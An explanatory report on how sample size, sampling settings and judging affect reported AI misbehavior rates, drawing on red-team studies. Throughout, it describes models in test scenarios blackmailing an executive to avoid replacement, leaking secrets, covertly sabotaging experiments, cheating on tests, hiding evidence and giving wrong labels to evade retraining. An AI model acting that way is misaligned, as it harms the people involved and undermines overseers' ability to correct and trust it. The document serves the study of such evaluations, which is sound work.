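# Sample sizes, sampling settings and uncertainty in reported AI misbehavior rates

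## What a reported misbehavior rate measures

A misbehavior rate is the fraction of trials in which an AI model did something its developer or user would object to, such as blackmailing a colleague, cheating on a test or sabotaging an assigned task. Most of these models are large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Many now work as agents that read files, send emails and run code with little supervision, so they can misbehave in ways a chatbot can't. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence. The results often appear as a chart with one bar per model, but whether a taller bar means a worse model depends on how the researchers obtained the rates.

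A *scenario* is the fixed situation, instructions and tools that researchers give the model. A *run* is one complete attempt by one model at one scenario. Published studies also use the terms sample, epoch, rollout or trajectory for a run. A *judge*, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, labels each run as misbehavior or not. If the judge labels k of n runs as misbehavior, the *misbehavior rate* is k/n.

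### From scenario to percentage

Probably the best-known figure of this kind is 96%, the rate at which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published it in 2025 with rates for 15 more of its own and other developers' models.

The number comes from a written scenario in which the model plays "Alex", an assistant that oversees a company's email and can send messages without human approval. Its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. The emails show that the company is abandoning that goal, that an executive named Kyle will replace Alex later the same day with a system with the opposite aims, and that Kyle is having an affair. The writers also ruled out ethical ways to stop the replacement. The emails imply that colleagues have already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, and that nobody can reach the chief executive or the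 board in time.

Anthropic then ran each of the 16 models on this text 100 times. Claude Sonnet 3.7, with some help from a program that searched for fixed strings, classified the transcripts. It found blackmail in 96 of Claude Opus 4's 100 runs, so that model's published rate is 96%. The rate was also 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, 79% for DeepSeek-R1, 15% for GPT-4o and zero for Llama 4 Maverick.

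Fortune (2025) reported several of these percentages and called DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest, although seven of the 16 models in Anthropic's full chart scored lower. Even among the high-scoring models, DeepSeek-R1 was below GPT-4.1 by only one run out of 100.

### Why identical runs end differently

Claude Opus 4 received the same text 100 times and blackmailed someone in 96 of the runs, but not in the other four. The runs differed because a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it computes for every token that could come next. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. One different word therefore changes the probabilities of everything after it, and the differences can grow over an agent's run, which can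 go on for thousands of tokens.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) documents this in 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software problems. In one pair of runs, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both runs used temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness, and they were identical for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source code. These plans were nearly the same, but the first run then searched a single file and the second a whole directory. The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second found the right place and succeeded.

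The pair was not unusual. One of the agents solved 15.5% of the problems in all five attempts and 52.9% in at least one of the five, so it solved more than a third of the problems in some attempts but not in others.

A model's decision to blackmail seems to be no more settled than its choice of search command in those coding problems. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) put Anthropic's blackmail scenario to four reasoning models, which write out their working before they act. For each model, they took 20 runs that had ended in blackmail, went back to individual sentences of the written reasoning, and had the model continue afresh from there 100 times. Sentences in which the model formed a plan affected the outcome, but sentences about its own survival made almost no difference, however alarming they look in a transcript. When the researchers swapped in sentences of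 doubt or ethical concern that the model might plausibly have produced at that point, the blackmail rate dropped, in some cases to zero. They conclude that a single run is not enough to explain what a reasoning model does, because the model defines a distribution of possible runs.

A statement such as "this model blackmails" is incomplete without a probability. The *underlying rate* is the rate that would appear if the same model, scenario and settings were run without limit. Nobody can observe it, so a study reports k/n, the share of its n runs in which the model misbehaved. *Sampling error* is the difference between k/n and the underlying rate that arises because the study made only a limited number of runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses the same idea in an equation, where the observed score on any language model test equals an underlying mean plus a random part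 that averages to zero.

### The binomial model

How large sampling error can be follows from a simple model. Treat every run as the toss of a biased coin that lands on "misbehavior" with probability p, the underlying rate, and suppose that no toss affects another. The chance of exactly k misbehaving runs in n is then

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The fraction at the front is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs misbehave, and the rest of the formula is the probability of each one. The formula gives the binomial distribution.

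Take a model with an underlying rate of 5% and give it 20 runs. The chance that a run is clean is 0.95, so the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The full range of results looks like this:

| Misbehaving runs out of 20 | Reported rate | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 37.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 18.9% |
| 3 or more | 15% or higher | 7.5% |

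The study reports the correct figure a little more than a third of the time, and it reports no misbehavior almost as often. If a second developer's model has the same underlying rate and also gets 20 runs, the two reported rates will differ about 69% of the time. In nearly one comparison in five, one model will show no misbehavior while the other shows 10% or more, and a reader of the chart will think one model is safe and the other is unsafe.

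The typical size of the scatter is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the underlying rate and n is the number of runs. Miller gives this formula as the standard error for any yes-or-no score. With an underlying rate of 80% and 100 runs, it comes to 4 percentage points, which is four times the gap between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 on the blackmail scenario.

The coin-toss comparison fits repeated runs of one scenario fairly well, since each run starts afresh from the same text. It fits less well if a developer updates the model during the study, or if the researchers pool runs from several scenarios, because scenarios differ in how much misbehavior they provoke.

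### Four questions behind one percentage

A reported rate such as 96% or 5% combines four sources of uncertainty: how much chance affected the count, whether the models ran under comparable settings, whether the judge labelled the runs correctly, and whether the scenario represents anything beyond itself. The binomial model covers only chance. More runs reduce that uncertainty but not the other three, so a study of 10,000 runs can produce a very precise rate that is still misleading.

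In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on a fixed scenario and had GPT-5.5 judge the transcripts. They explain that the error bars on their charts show how much a rate could change if they drew another 20 runs, and don't account for the judge's mistakes.

The same study shows how settings can change a rate. In one experiment the models had to label transcripts of another model's behavior, and misbehavior meant returning a wrong label. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 50.0% of 90 calls when it could write up to about 10,000 tokens, and in 74.4% when the limit was about 32,000. The lower limit had cut some calls off before the model gave a label, and those calls could not count as misbehavior. If two developers' models had behaved the same way but run under different limits, the chart would have shown a gap of 24 points between them. Kaur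 makes the general point that a harm rate depends on the testing procedure, the scoring rule, the threat under study and how the researchers drew their runs, as well as on the model.

A run can be mislabelled because the judge errs or because the definition of misbehavior is too narrow or too broad. In one of Anthropic's runs, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Kyle's wife about his affair, posing as an automated security system, instead of blackmailing him. A definition that covers only blackmail excludes that run. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticize a study of cheating at chess for using a definition of hacking so broad that it included moves that were merely unexpected, which may just be bad moves. They add that perfect behavior is the wrong baseline, because randomness in a model's output will produce some lapses without any bad intent.

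In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to count runs in which models attempted to cheat in its hacking tests. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. It presents its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 14.1%, or 67 of 475 runs according to The Decoder. Calling that a lower bound assumes that the monitor missed more cheating runs than it wrongly flagged, which is plausible after so much work on false alarms but not certain.

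What the scenario represents is the hardest of the four to settle, and statistics helps least with it. Anthropic also ran a version of the blackmail scenario in which the replacement system had the same goals as Alex, so that only the threat of replacement remained. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero, while Claude Opus 4's fell only from 96% to 86%. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from zero in the original to 12% after a small addition to the prompt. Each rate is a good estimate, but only for the one text tested. Anthropic had also revised the scenario repeatedly, testing it on two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, to make misbehavior more likely. A low rate for another company's model may mean only that nobody searched for a version in which that model misbehaves.

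Summerfield and colleagues go further and argue that rates from such contrived stories are relatively weak evidence of how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls the underlying problem a "proxy-of-a-proxy", because researchers first turn an abstract idea such as safety into a scenario and then reduce the model's response to a number. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, makes a related distinction for tests made of many questions. It separates performance on the questions in the test from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs of a single scenario provide evidence only about how the model behaves in that scenario.

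Later work from Anthropic gives an example of an accurately measured low rate that was a poor guide to the rest of a model's behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented dilemmas that resembled the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

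### Comparing developers when misbehavior is rare

The relevant comparison here is between models from several developers in a single scenario, where researchers ask whether differences in misbehavior rates reflect differences between the models. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, for example, an AI agent at a laboratory objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run, and the judge records whether the agent secretly tampers with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro tampered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20, and the other ten models in none of their 200 runs combined.

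Chance is unlikely to explain a difference between 11 misbehaving runs and 0, but it could easily explain a difference between 1 and 0. A model with an underlying misbehavior rate of 5% would show no misbehavior in 20 runs more than a third of the time, so any one of the ten models with no recorded misbehavior could be no better than Kimi K2.6. The ten almost certainly don't all have a 5% rate, because 200 runs at that rate would all be clean less than once in 25,000 attempts. The results are therefore fairly informative about the ten models as a group but show very little about which of them is safest.

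Small samples cause the most trouble when the behavior is rare, because the typical error shrinks more slowly than the rate does. With 100 runs and an underlying rate of 50%, the typical error is 5 points, a tenth of the rate. At 1% it is about 1 point, as large as the rate itself, and more than a third of such studies would record no misbehavior. The judge's mistakes also matter more at low rates. One wrongly flagged run doubles the rate if it turns 1 out of 100 into 2, but barely changes it if it turns 95 into 96.

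Anthropic says its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward have stopped blackmailing in testing and have perfect scores on the original blackmail evaluation, according to the Jerusalem Post. But a perfect score is weak evidence about rare events. In one of Kaur's examples, one model misbehaves once in 1,000 trials and another half as often. A test of 520 independent trials would most likely find no misbehavior in either model. The chance of finding none is about 59% for the first model and about 77% for the second.

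## How many runs published studies use and how often they report uncertainty

Published comparisons of misbehavior across developers usually use far fewer than 520 runs per model. Anthropic used 100 runs for each rate in its 2025 blackmail study, and Lynch and colleagues used 20 in the summer 2026 follow-up. Two other studies are useful for comparison. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) counted how often chatbots claim to be taking a real-world action that they can't take, such as calling the police. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) counted replies that comfort a user without helping with what the user asked, which is misbehavior only in a loose sense.

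The table lists experiments with different numbers of runs in separate rows. The last column shows whether the paper gives a *95% interval*, a range from a procedure that captures the underlying rate in about 95 of 100 repeated studies.

| Study and experiment | Date | Models | Runs per model and condition | Settings stated | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, blackmail and espionage | June 2025 | 16 | 100 | No temperature in the main post | No intervals in the main post |
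| Anthropic, "test or real?" prompt | June 2025 | 1 | 500 | No temperature in the main post | No intervals in the main post |
| Lynch and colleagues, workplace scenarios | Summer 2026 | 12 or 13 | 20 | No temperature in the main text | 95% intervals (Wilson) |
| Lynch and colleagues, labelling transcripts | Summer 2026 | 9 or more | 90 | Output limit, but no temperature in the main text | 95% intervals (bootstrap) |
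| Lynch and colleagues, labelling after an audit | Summer 2026 | 3 | 10 | No temperature in the main text | 95% intervals (Wilson) |
| Lee | July 2026 | 8 | 100 | Default temperatures, dates of testing | 95% intervals (Wilson), in an appendix |
| Ariel and Laban | 2026 | 18 | 1 reply to each of 230 scenarios | Temperature 0.7, no system prompt | Statistical tests between groups of models |

These studies are examples, not a representative sample. All three from 2026 report intervals or tests, which may mean practice is improving, but three studies are too few to establish a trend.

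### Anthropic's 100 runs per condition

Anthropic published its 2025 study as a web post, with captions that give the number of runs behind each chart. Readers have to work out from that number how much a rate might change if the experiment were repeated.

The post opens with a chart of blackmail rates for five models. The Wilson method, a standard way of computing an interval for a proportion, gives about 90% to 98% for Claude Opus 4's rate of 96%, and 89% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95%. The interval is 71% to 87% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, both at 80%, and 70% to 86% for DeepSeek-R1 at 79%. So 100 runs per model are enough to separate the top two models from the other three, but not to rank the models within either group.

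In the espionage scenario, the model works at a military contractor and has access to defense blueprints. The conflict of goals is the same as in the blackmail scenario. Someone claiming to represent a rival company that shares the model's goal asks for the blueprints. In the version with results for all 16 models, the emails also guarantee that nobody will shut the model down or restrict it, so it can't be leaking the documents to save itself.

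Every model leaked them at least some of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in all 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 99, DeepSeek-R1 in 73 and Claude Opus 4 in 57. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the lowest rate, at 4%.

The models rank very differently for espionage than for blackmail. Claude Opus 4 tied for the highest blackmail rate but came ninth for espionage. Qwen3-235B blackmailed in 9% of runs and leaked documents in 76%. With 100 runs per model, sampling error can't explain differences that large, and more runs would have made both rankings more precise without making them agree.

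In a third scenario, the model could cause an executive's death by canceling an emergency alert. Chance had a less visible role here because it could affect which models were included in the results. To exclude models that had misunderstood the situation, Anthropic ran a control version in which the model had no reason to cause the executive's death, and dropped any model that canceled the alert in more than 1% of control runs. Ten models remained in the chart.

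If the control also had 100 runs per model, the rule dropped any model with two or more cancellations. A model with an underlying cancellation rate of 2% in the control would then have about a 40% chance of being kept. Sampling error may therefore have affected which models appear in the chart, and an interval on each bar would not show that.

The largest sample in the post is 500 runs, from an experiment on Claude Opus 4 alone. The researchers added an instruction to decide first whether the situation was a test or a real deployment. The model said it was real in 21.4% of runs and a test in 64.8%. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test.

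Those percentages correspond to about 59 of 107 runs and 21 of 324, a gap far too large to be chance. With the usual 100 runs, though, the first group would have had only about 21, and a smaller gap would have been hard to tell from noise. A study that plans to split its runs by what the model wrote needs enough runs in the smallest group, because that group's size limits how small a difference the comparison can detect.

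### Twenty runs and a warning against ranking

In 2025, Lynch and colleagues gave each model a fixed text, but in 2026 another AI model, the auditor, used a tool called Petri to play the human colleagues and simulate the workplace over many turns. Results could therefore differ between runs because of what the auditor wrote as well as what the tested model wrote. The variation across the 20 runs per model combines both sources.

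The researchers put 95% Wilson intervals on their charts of these scenarios. They say that 20 runs can show that a behavior recurs in a model but are "not enough to rank models by rate". Their leaking scenario shows why. An AI assistant at a laboratory learns that a published safety claim is probably wrong, and the judge records whether it sends confidential material outside the company without authorization. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked material in 3 of 20 runs, six models did in 1 of 20, and another six never did.

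The 13 models may differ in how often they leak, but these runs give little reason to think so. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, at 15%, yet the results are about what 13 equally risky models would produce. If every model had the overall rate of 3.5% (9 leaks in 260 runs), the binomial formula predicts that between six and seven of them would show no leaks, and six did. There would also be about a one-in-three chance that at least one model would leak three times or more.

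The gaps are much larger in the fraud scenario. A startup founder asks an AI agent to help close the company, and the judge records whether the agent alters company records in a way that could hide evidence against the founder. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in 17 each. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

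The Wilson interval is about 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20 and 0% to 16% for 0 out of 20. Twenty runs are therefore enough to separate models with these two results, at least for this scenario, but not to order DeepSeek V4 and Grok 4.3. The warning against ranking is slightly too strong if it means that no two models can be put in order.

In one experiment, ten runs per model were enough to show a difference between two models. The researchers asked the auditing model to label the behavior it had just seen and told it that the correct label would be used to train that behavior out of other models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in none. The intervals for these two rates, 72% to 100% and 0% to 28%, are very wide but far apart.

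Readers also need to check which behavior an interval covers. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro tampered covertly in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in eight others, for example by placing a hold on the experiment and telling the team. The intervals on that chart are for both kinds of interference combined, which is 19 of 20 runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the 11 covert runs alone, the Wilson method gives an interval of about 34% to 74%. That easily supports the claim that the behavior recurs, but it is consistent with covert sabotage in a third of runs or in almost three quarters.

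The researchers divided their already small samples further when they looked for an explanation. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Lynch and colleagues call splits of this size weak evidence either way, which seems right, since a different outcome in one run would noticeably change the comparison.

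Their other reason against ranking is that, like the 2025 researchers, they refined each scenario on only a few models. During development, they tested the sabotage scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fraud scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the leaking scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recommend fixed, shared versions of such scenarios that don't favor any developer.

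### Two other designs

Lee ran 17 short situations 100 times on each of eight models, for a total of 13,600 runs. In one situation, two library visitors argue in front of an AI assistant about who was using a book. The assistant claimed a power it didn't have in 100% of runs for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 33% for Grok 4.5, 31% for GPT-5.6 and none for Qwen3-235B. Most of these gaps are much too large to be sampling error, but the gap between Grok and GPT could be, since their intervals are about 25% to 43% and 23% to 41%.

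Lee gives an interval for every rate but puts more weight on patterns that hold across models than on differences between them. For instance, the study tested six everyday service situations in two forms, one in which several people talked to the assistant and one in which a single person described what had happened. With the six situations combined, all eight models made more of these false claims when several people were talking. Such a pattern depends much less on any one model's exact rate than a difference between two models does.

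Ariel and Laban instead used many scenarios, with each of 18 models replying once to each of 230. A few runs failed, leaving 4,134 replies. On the 130 scenarios designed to tempt a model into offering comfort instead of help, the failure rate ranged across models from zero to 37.7% (49 of 130). One reply per scenario can't show how often a model fails in a particular situation, but it gives a better idea of how the model behaves across situations. Britain's AI Security Institute also counted cheating across many hacking tasks.

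The researchers also kept each of these scenarios only if it elicited the failure from at least one leading model, and redesigned those that did not. The failure rates therefore describe deliberately difficult cases and don't measure how often ordinary advice goes wrong.

### Why evaluators use small samples

Realistic runs take a lot of work. Anthropic first demonstrated blackmail with a model that operated a simulated desktop by looking at screenshots and moving a mouse. The company found this too cumbersome for hundreds of experiments across many models, so it rewrote the scenario as plain text. The text version was somewhat less realistic, but it made 100 runs per condition practical, which made the results more precise. Lynch and colleagues kept the long, interactive scenarios and accepted 20 runs, each of which required an auditing model and a judge as well as the model under test.

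Human review also limits the number of runs. Lee reports that an automated classifier agreed with human labels only about 70% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, so two people relabelled all 13,600 responses. Ariel and Laban each scored every reply in their study. This is feasible when responses are a few paragraphs long, but it would be much harder with transcripts of agents that read files, send messages and edit code over many steps. The people who read those transcripts are often the few researchers who designed the scenario.

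Some researchers want to publish quickly. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and released early observations on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognizes when it is being tested. Apollo said that the analysis was less rigorous than its published papers and that it was sharing the results because they were timely.

The most common scientific justification is that the study only aims to show that a behavior exists. Summerfield and colleagues quote an earlier study in which a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers examined a single example, which they called an "existence proof", and made no claim about how likely the behavior was in practice. Lynch and colleagues similarly describe their frequencies as rough estimates that supplement case studies they chose for their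 striking transcripts.

This argument is good but limited. One correctly labelled run proves that a model can misbehave in a scenario, and a few more rule out a freak event. A developer who sees 11 sabotages in 20 runs has enough evidence to decide whether the failure is worth fixing. But the argument doesn't support claims that a behavior is absent, or that one company's model does it less than another's. Readers can easily draw those conclusions from a chart with one bar per model, whatever the text beside it says. Summerfield and colleagues similarly complain that caveats in this field often disappear when journalists or other researchers cite the result.

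### Error bars in developers' own reports

Many misbehavior rates first appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), these cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods, although some evaluators and companies publish more elsewhere. The cards therefore often give readers little basis for judging the uncertainty in outside tests.

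In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) found that nearly all the error bars in recent charts of model capabilities showed only one standard error, the typical size of the scatter, on each side of the score. A bar of that length captures the underlying value only about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is roughly twice as long.

A chart can look quite different depending on whether its error bars show one standard error or a 95% interval. For 79 misbehaving runs out of 100, one standard error on each side gives 75% to 83%, while the 95% Wilson interval is 70% to 86%. A second model at 88% would have a standard-error bar from about 85% to 91%, so the two bars would look clearly separate. The 95% intervals would overlap. Overlap alone doesn't show whether the models really differ, but a reader who mistakes standard-error bars for 95% intervals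 will be too confident.

Error bars often lack clear labels as well. Arawjo found that Anthropic described some error bars as the product of bootstrap sampling, which repeatedly redraws from the study's own data, but didn't state whether they showed standard errors or intervals. Scale AI, which publishes model rankings, labelled its plus-or-minus figure only as a range. The only clear use of 95% intervals he found was by METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. His survey was informal and concerned capability scores, so it can't establish how system cards present misbehavior rates, but it gives readers a reason to check what error bars show before comparing them.

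### What audits of AI evaluations have found

The largest review of statistical practice covers benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most of them published between 2020 and 2024. They used keyword searches, an AI filter and human screening to select 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered the same list of questions about each paper. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

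That figure depends on the reviewers' judgment. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 across all the questions, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The true share of papers that report uncertainty could easily be some way above or below 16%, but the errors would have to be very large for it to be more than half.

An earlier and much smaller audit, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), found better practice. Of the 24 benchmarks it scored, 14 neither tested the same model repeatedly nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. The other ten (42%) did at least one of these. The two audits don't really conflict, because *BetterBench* concentrated on widely used benchmarks and gave credit for repeated testing, while Bean and colleagues included every suitable conference paper they could find.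 *BetterBench* dates from 2024, so it is now mainly useful as history.

Settings are reported even less often. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, covering 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Temperature was missing for 93.9% of these combinations and the limit on output length for 95.6%. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, they had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, and the developers filled in none.

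Some settings may be recorded as missing because of how the results reached the database. The researchers drew on leaderboards, automatic converters and community contributions, so a temperature given only in a paper's appendix could count as missing. Still, most readers also see scores on a leaderboard or chart, without the appendix.

The same audit found 181 cases in which several organizations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. This is a reason not to combine one company's published rate with another's. But the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error, and some of those differences are probably due to chance.

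None of these audits covers misbehavior studies specifically. The 16% figure can't be applied to them because Bean and colleagues examined conference papers and, as they acknowledge, left out benchmarks that industry laboratories released without formal peer review. Misbehavior studies are often released this way. When Summerfield and colleagues reviewed research on AI scheming in July 2025, they found that none of the main studies they cited as evidence had yet been peer reviewed.

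Their review is the closest thing to an audit of this field, but it doesn't count how many studies report intervals, so the share of misbehavior studies that report uncertainty properly remains unknown. They found that most papers gave simple percentages for how often a model misbehaved and tended to focus their discussion on selected transcripts. They also found that more papers were adding control conditions and statistics, and that a few had preregistered parts of their analysis.

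### What the guidance asks for

Miller (2024) makes the most specific recommendations, and most of them apply to misbehavior studies with small changes. He asks evaluators to report the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. When questions come in related groups, the standard error should account for similarity within each group. When two models answer the same questions, the analysis should compare them question by question. He also recommends asking each question several times to reduce noise, and calculating beforehand whether the study has the statistical *power* to detect a difference of the size that matters.

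For a single scenario, the first and last of these matter most. A chart of blackmail rates would show "100 runs" and a standard error of 4 points next to DeepSeek-R1's 79%, and the researchers would have chosen 100 runs based on which differences in rates they wanted to detect. The checklist from Bean and colleagues similarly includes the sample size, a justification of its power, and an uncertainty estimate for every main score.

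NIST, the US standards institute, has produced two documents on the subject in 2026. In one, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it asked for public comments until March 31 on a draft guide to running benchmarks and acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

The second, more technical document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), proposes analyzing results with a model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system. According to NIST, this approach measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods when tested on 22 leading language models and three popular benchmarks. It can also show how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions. That could be valuable for a study with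 dozens of misbehavior scenarios, but would be of little use for a study with only one, because there are no differences between scenarios to estimate.

Official guidance has been slower to deal with agents. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document that excludes agent evaluations, adversarial testing and the interpretation of results. The network notes that many of the practices still apply to agents, and refers readers elsewhere for the additional problems agents raise, including how reliably an agent behaves from one run to the next. Most studies in this section fall into at least one excluded category.

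Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, makes part of the reporting easy with a function, stderr(), that calculates the standard error of a score. Miller confirms that the function uses the correct general formula. The formula works well for a benchmark with hundreds of questions and a middling score, but it fails when every run has the same result, because it estimates the scatter from the differences between runs. For a model with no misbehavior in 20 runs, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty that the model never misbehaves. The Wilson interval for the same runs reaches up to 16%.

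## Setting temperature and other options across providers' APIs

Researchers send most runs through an API, the interface that lets other programs use a developer's model. Each request can set how random the output is, how long the model reasons and how much it can write. The developer's default applies to any setting the request omits. Developers choose different defaults and allow different changes, so a study can give every model the same scenario and number of runs and still test them under different conditions.

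### How temperature changes a rate

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every token the model could pick. At a temperature of 1, the scores are unchanged, so the model uses the probabilities its training produced. A lower temperature widens the differences between scores, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a higher temperature shrinks those differences.

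Suppose a whole run depended on one choice between two options, and the model picked the misbehaving one 10% of the time at temperature 1, or odds of 1 to 9. According to the formula, a temperature of T raises those odds to the power 1/T, so they fall to about 1 to 23 at 0.7 and about 1 to 1,500 at 0.3. The table shows the resulting rates and those for a model that misbehaves 60% of the time at temperature 1.

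| Temperature | Rate for the 10% model | Rate for the 60% model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.07% | 79% |
| 0 (always the likeliest option) | 0% | 100% |

A team that tested the first model at 0.7 would report less than half as much misbehavior as a team that tested it at 1.0. A low temperature makes a model's most likely behavior even more likely. For the second model that behavior is to misbehave, so a low temperature doesn't make models safer in general.

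The result also depends on the number of alternatives. If the misbehaving option has a probability of 10% and 18 harmless ones have 5% each, the misbehaving option is the most likely of the 19. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 then raises its probability to about 36%.

A real run involves thousands of token choices, and temperature affects all of them. The model can reach the same misbehavior through many different wordings, or begin to misbehave and then stop. Macar and colleagues found that sentences of doubt in a model's reasoning lowered its blackmail rate. If such doubts are usually unlikely continuations, a lower temperature would remove some of them and could raise the rate. Researchers can't calculate the rate at temperature 0.7 from the rate at 1.0, so they have to measure it with runs at 0.7.

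*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model, given one prompt, produced no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. This is weak evidence that temperature matters, because if both settings had the same harm rate and the same number of samples, all four harmful outputs would occur at 1.0 one time in 16.

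Their main method searches for harmful continuations and adds up their probabilities, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the chance of harm. When they asked a small Llama model for bomb ingredients, this minimum was about 4 in 10 quintillion at temperature 0.2, 6 in 10 million at 0.8, and 4 in 10 million at 1.0. The search was limited, so the true probabilities may follow a different pattern, but the range suggests that temperature can greatly change how often rare behavior occurs.

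### Top-p and reasoning effort

*Top-p*, a second control on randomness, limits the model to the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With top-p at 0.8, the 10% model in the example could never misbehave, because the other option reaches 80% by itself. A study that reports its temperature but not its top-p therefore omits a setting that can turn a low rate into zero. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens.

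*Reasoning effort*, which some developers call thinking level, controls how much work a model does before it answers. *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026) describes it as how long the model may work on a private draft. Reasoning effort isn't a measure of randomness, and two runs at the same effort can still differ.

More effort could raise or lower misbehavior. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to identify an ethical problem, but also to work out a scheme or recognize that it is in a test. Effort levels also differ between models. Claude Fable 5.2 has five, while Gemini 3.8 Flash has three, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*. "Medium" may not mean the same amount of reasoning on one model as on another.

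Defaults differ even within one company. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives high as the default effort level for Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5. It warns that a request without an effort setting will run one level higher on Fable than on Opus 5.5, without returning an error. Google Cloud lists high as the default for Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen, and medium for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon.

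Effort also interacts with the output length limit. On Claude Fable 5.2, reasoning counts toward that limit, so a run with a small limit can end before the model writes any visible text or takes any action. A judge would probably label that run as clean, which is the problem Lynch and colleagues met in their labelling experiment.

### What each developer allows

The table shows temperature settings for seven developers. The entries for xAI, DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot are from 2025 and are worth rechecking before a study, because the other three developers have all tightened their rules.

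| Developer | Default temperature | Permitted range | What users can't set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 0 to 2 | Temperature on most reasoning models |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 0 to 1 on older models | Temperature, top-p and top-k on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.2 |
| Google | 1.0 on Gemini 3 | 0 to 2 on older models | Temperature, top-p and top-k from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward |
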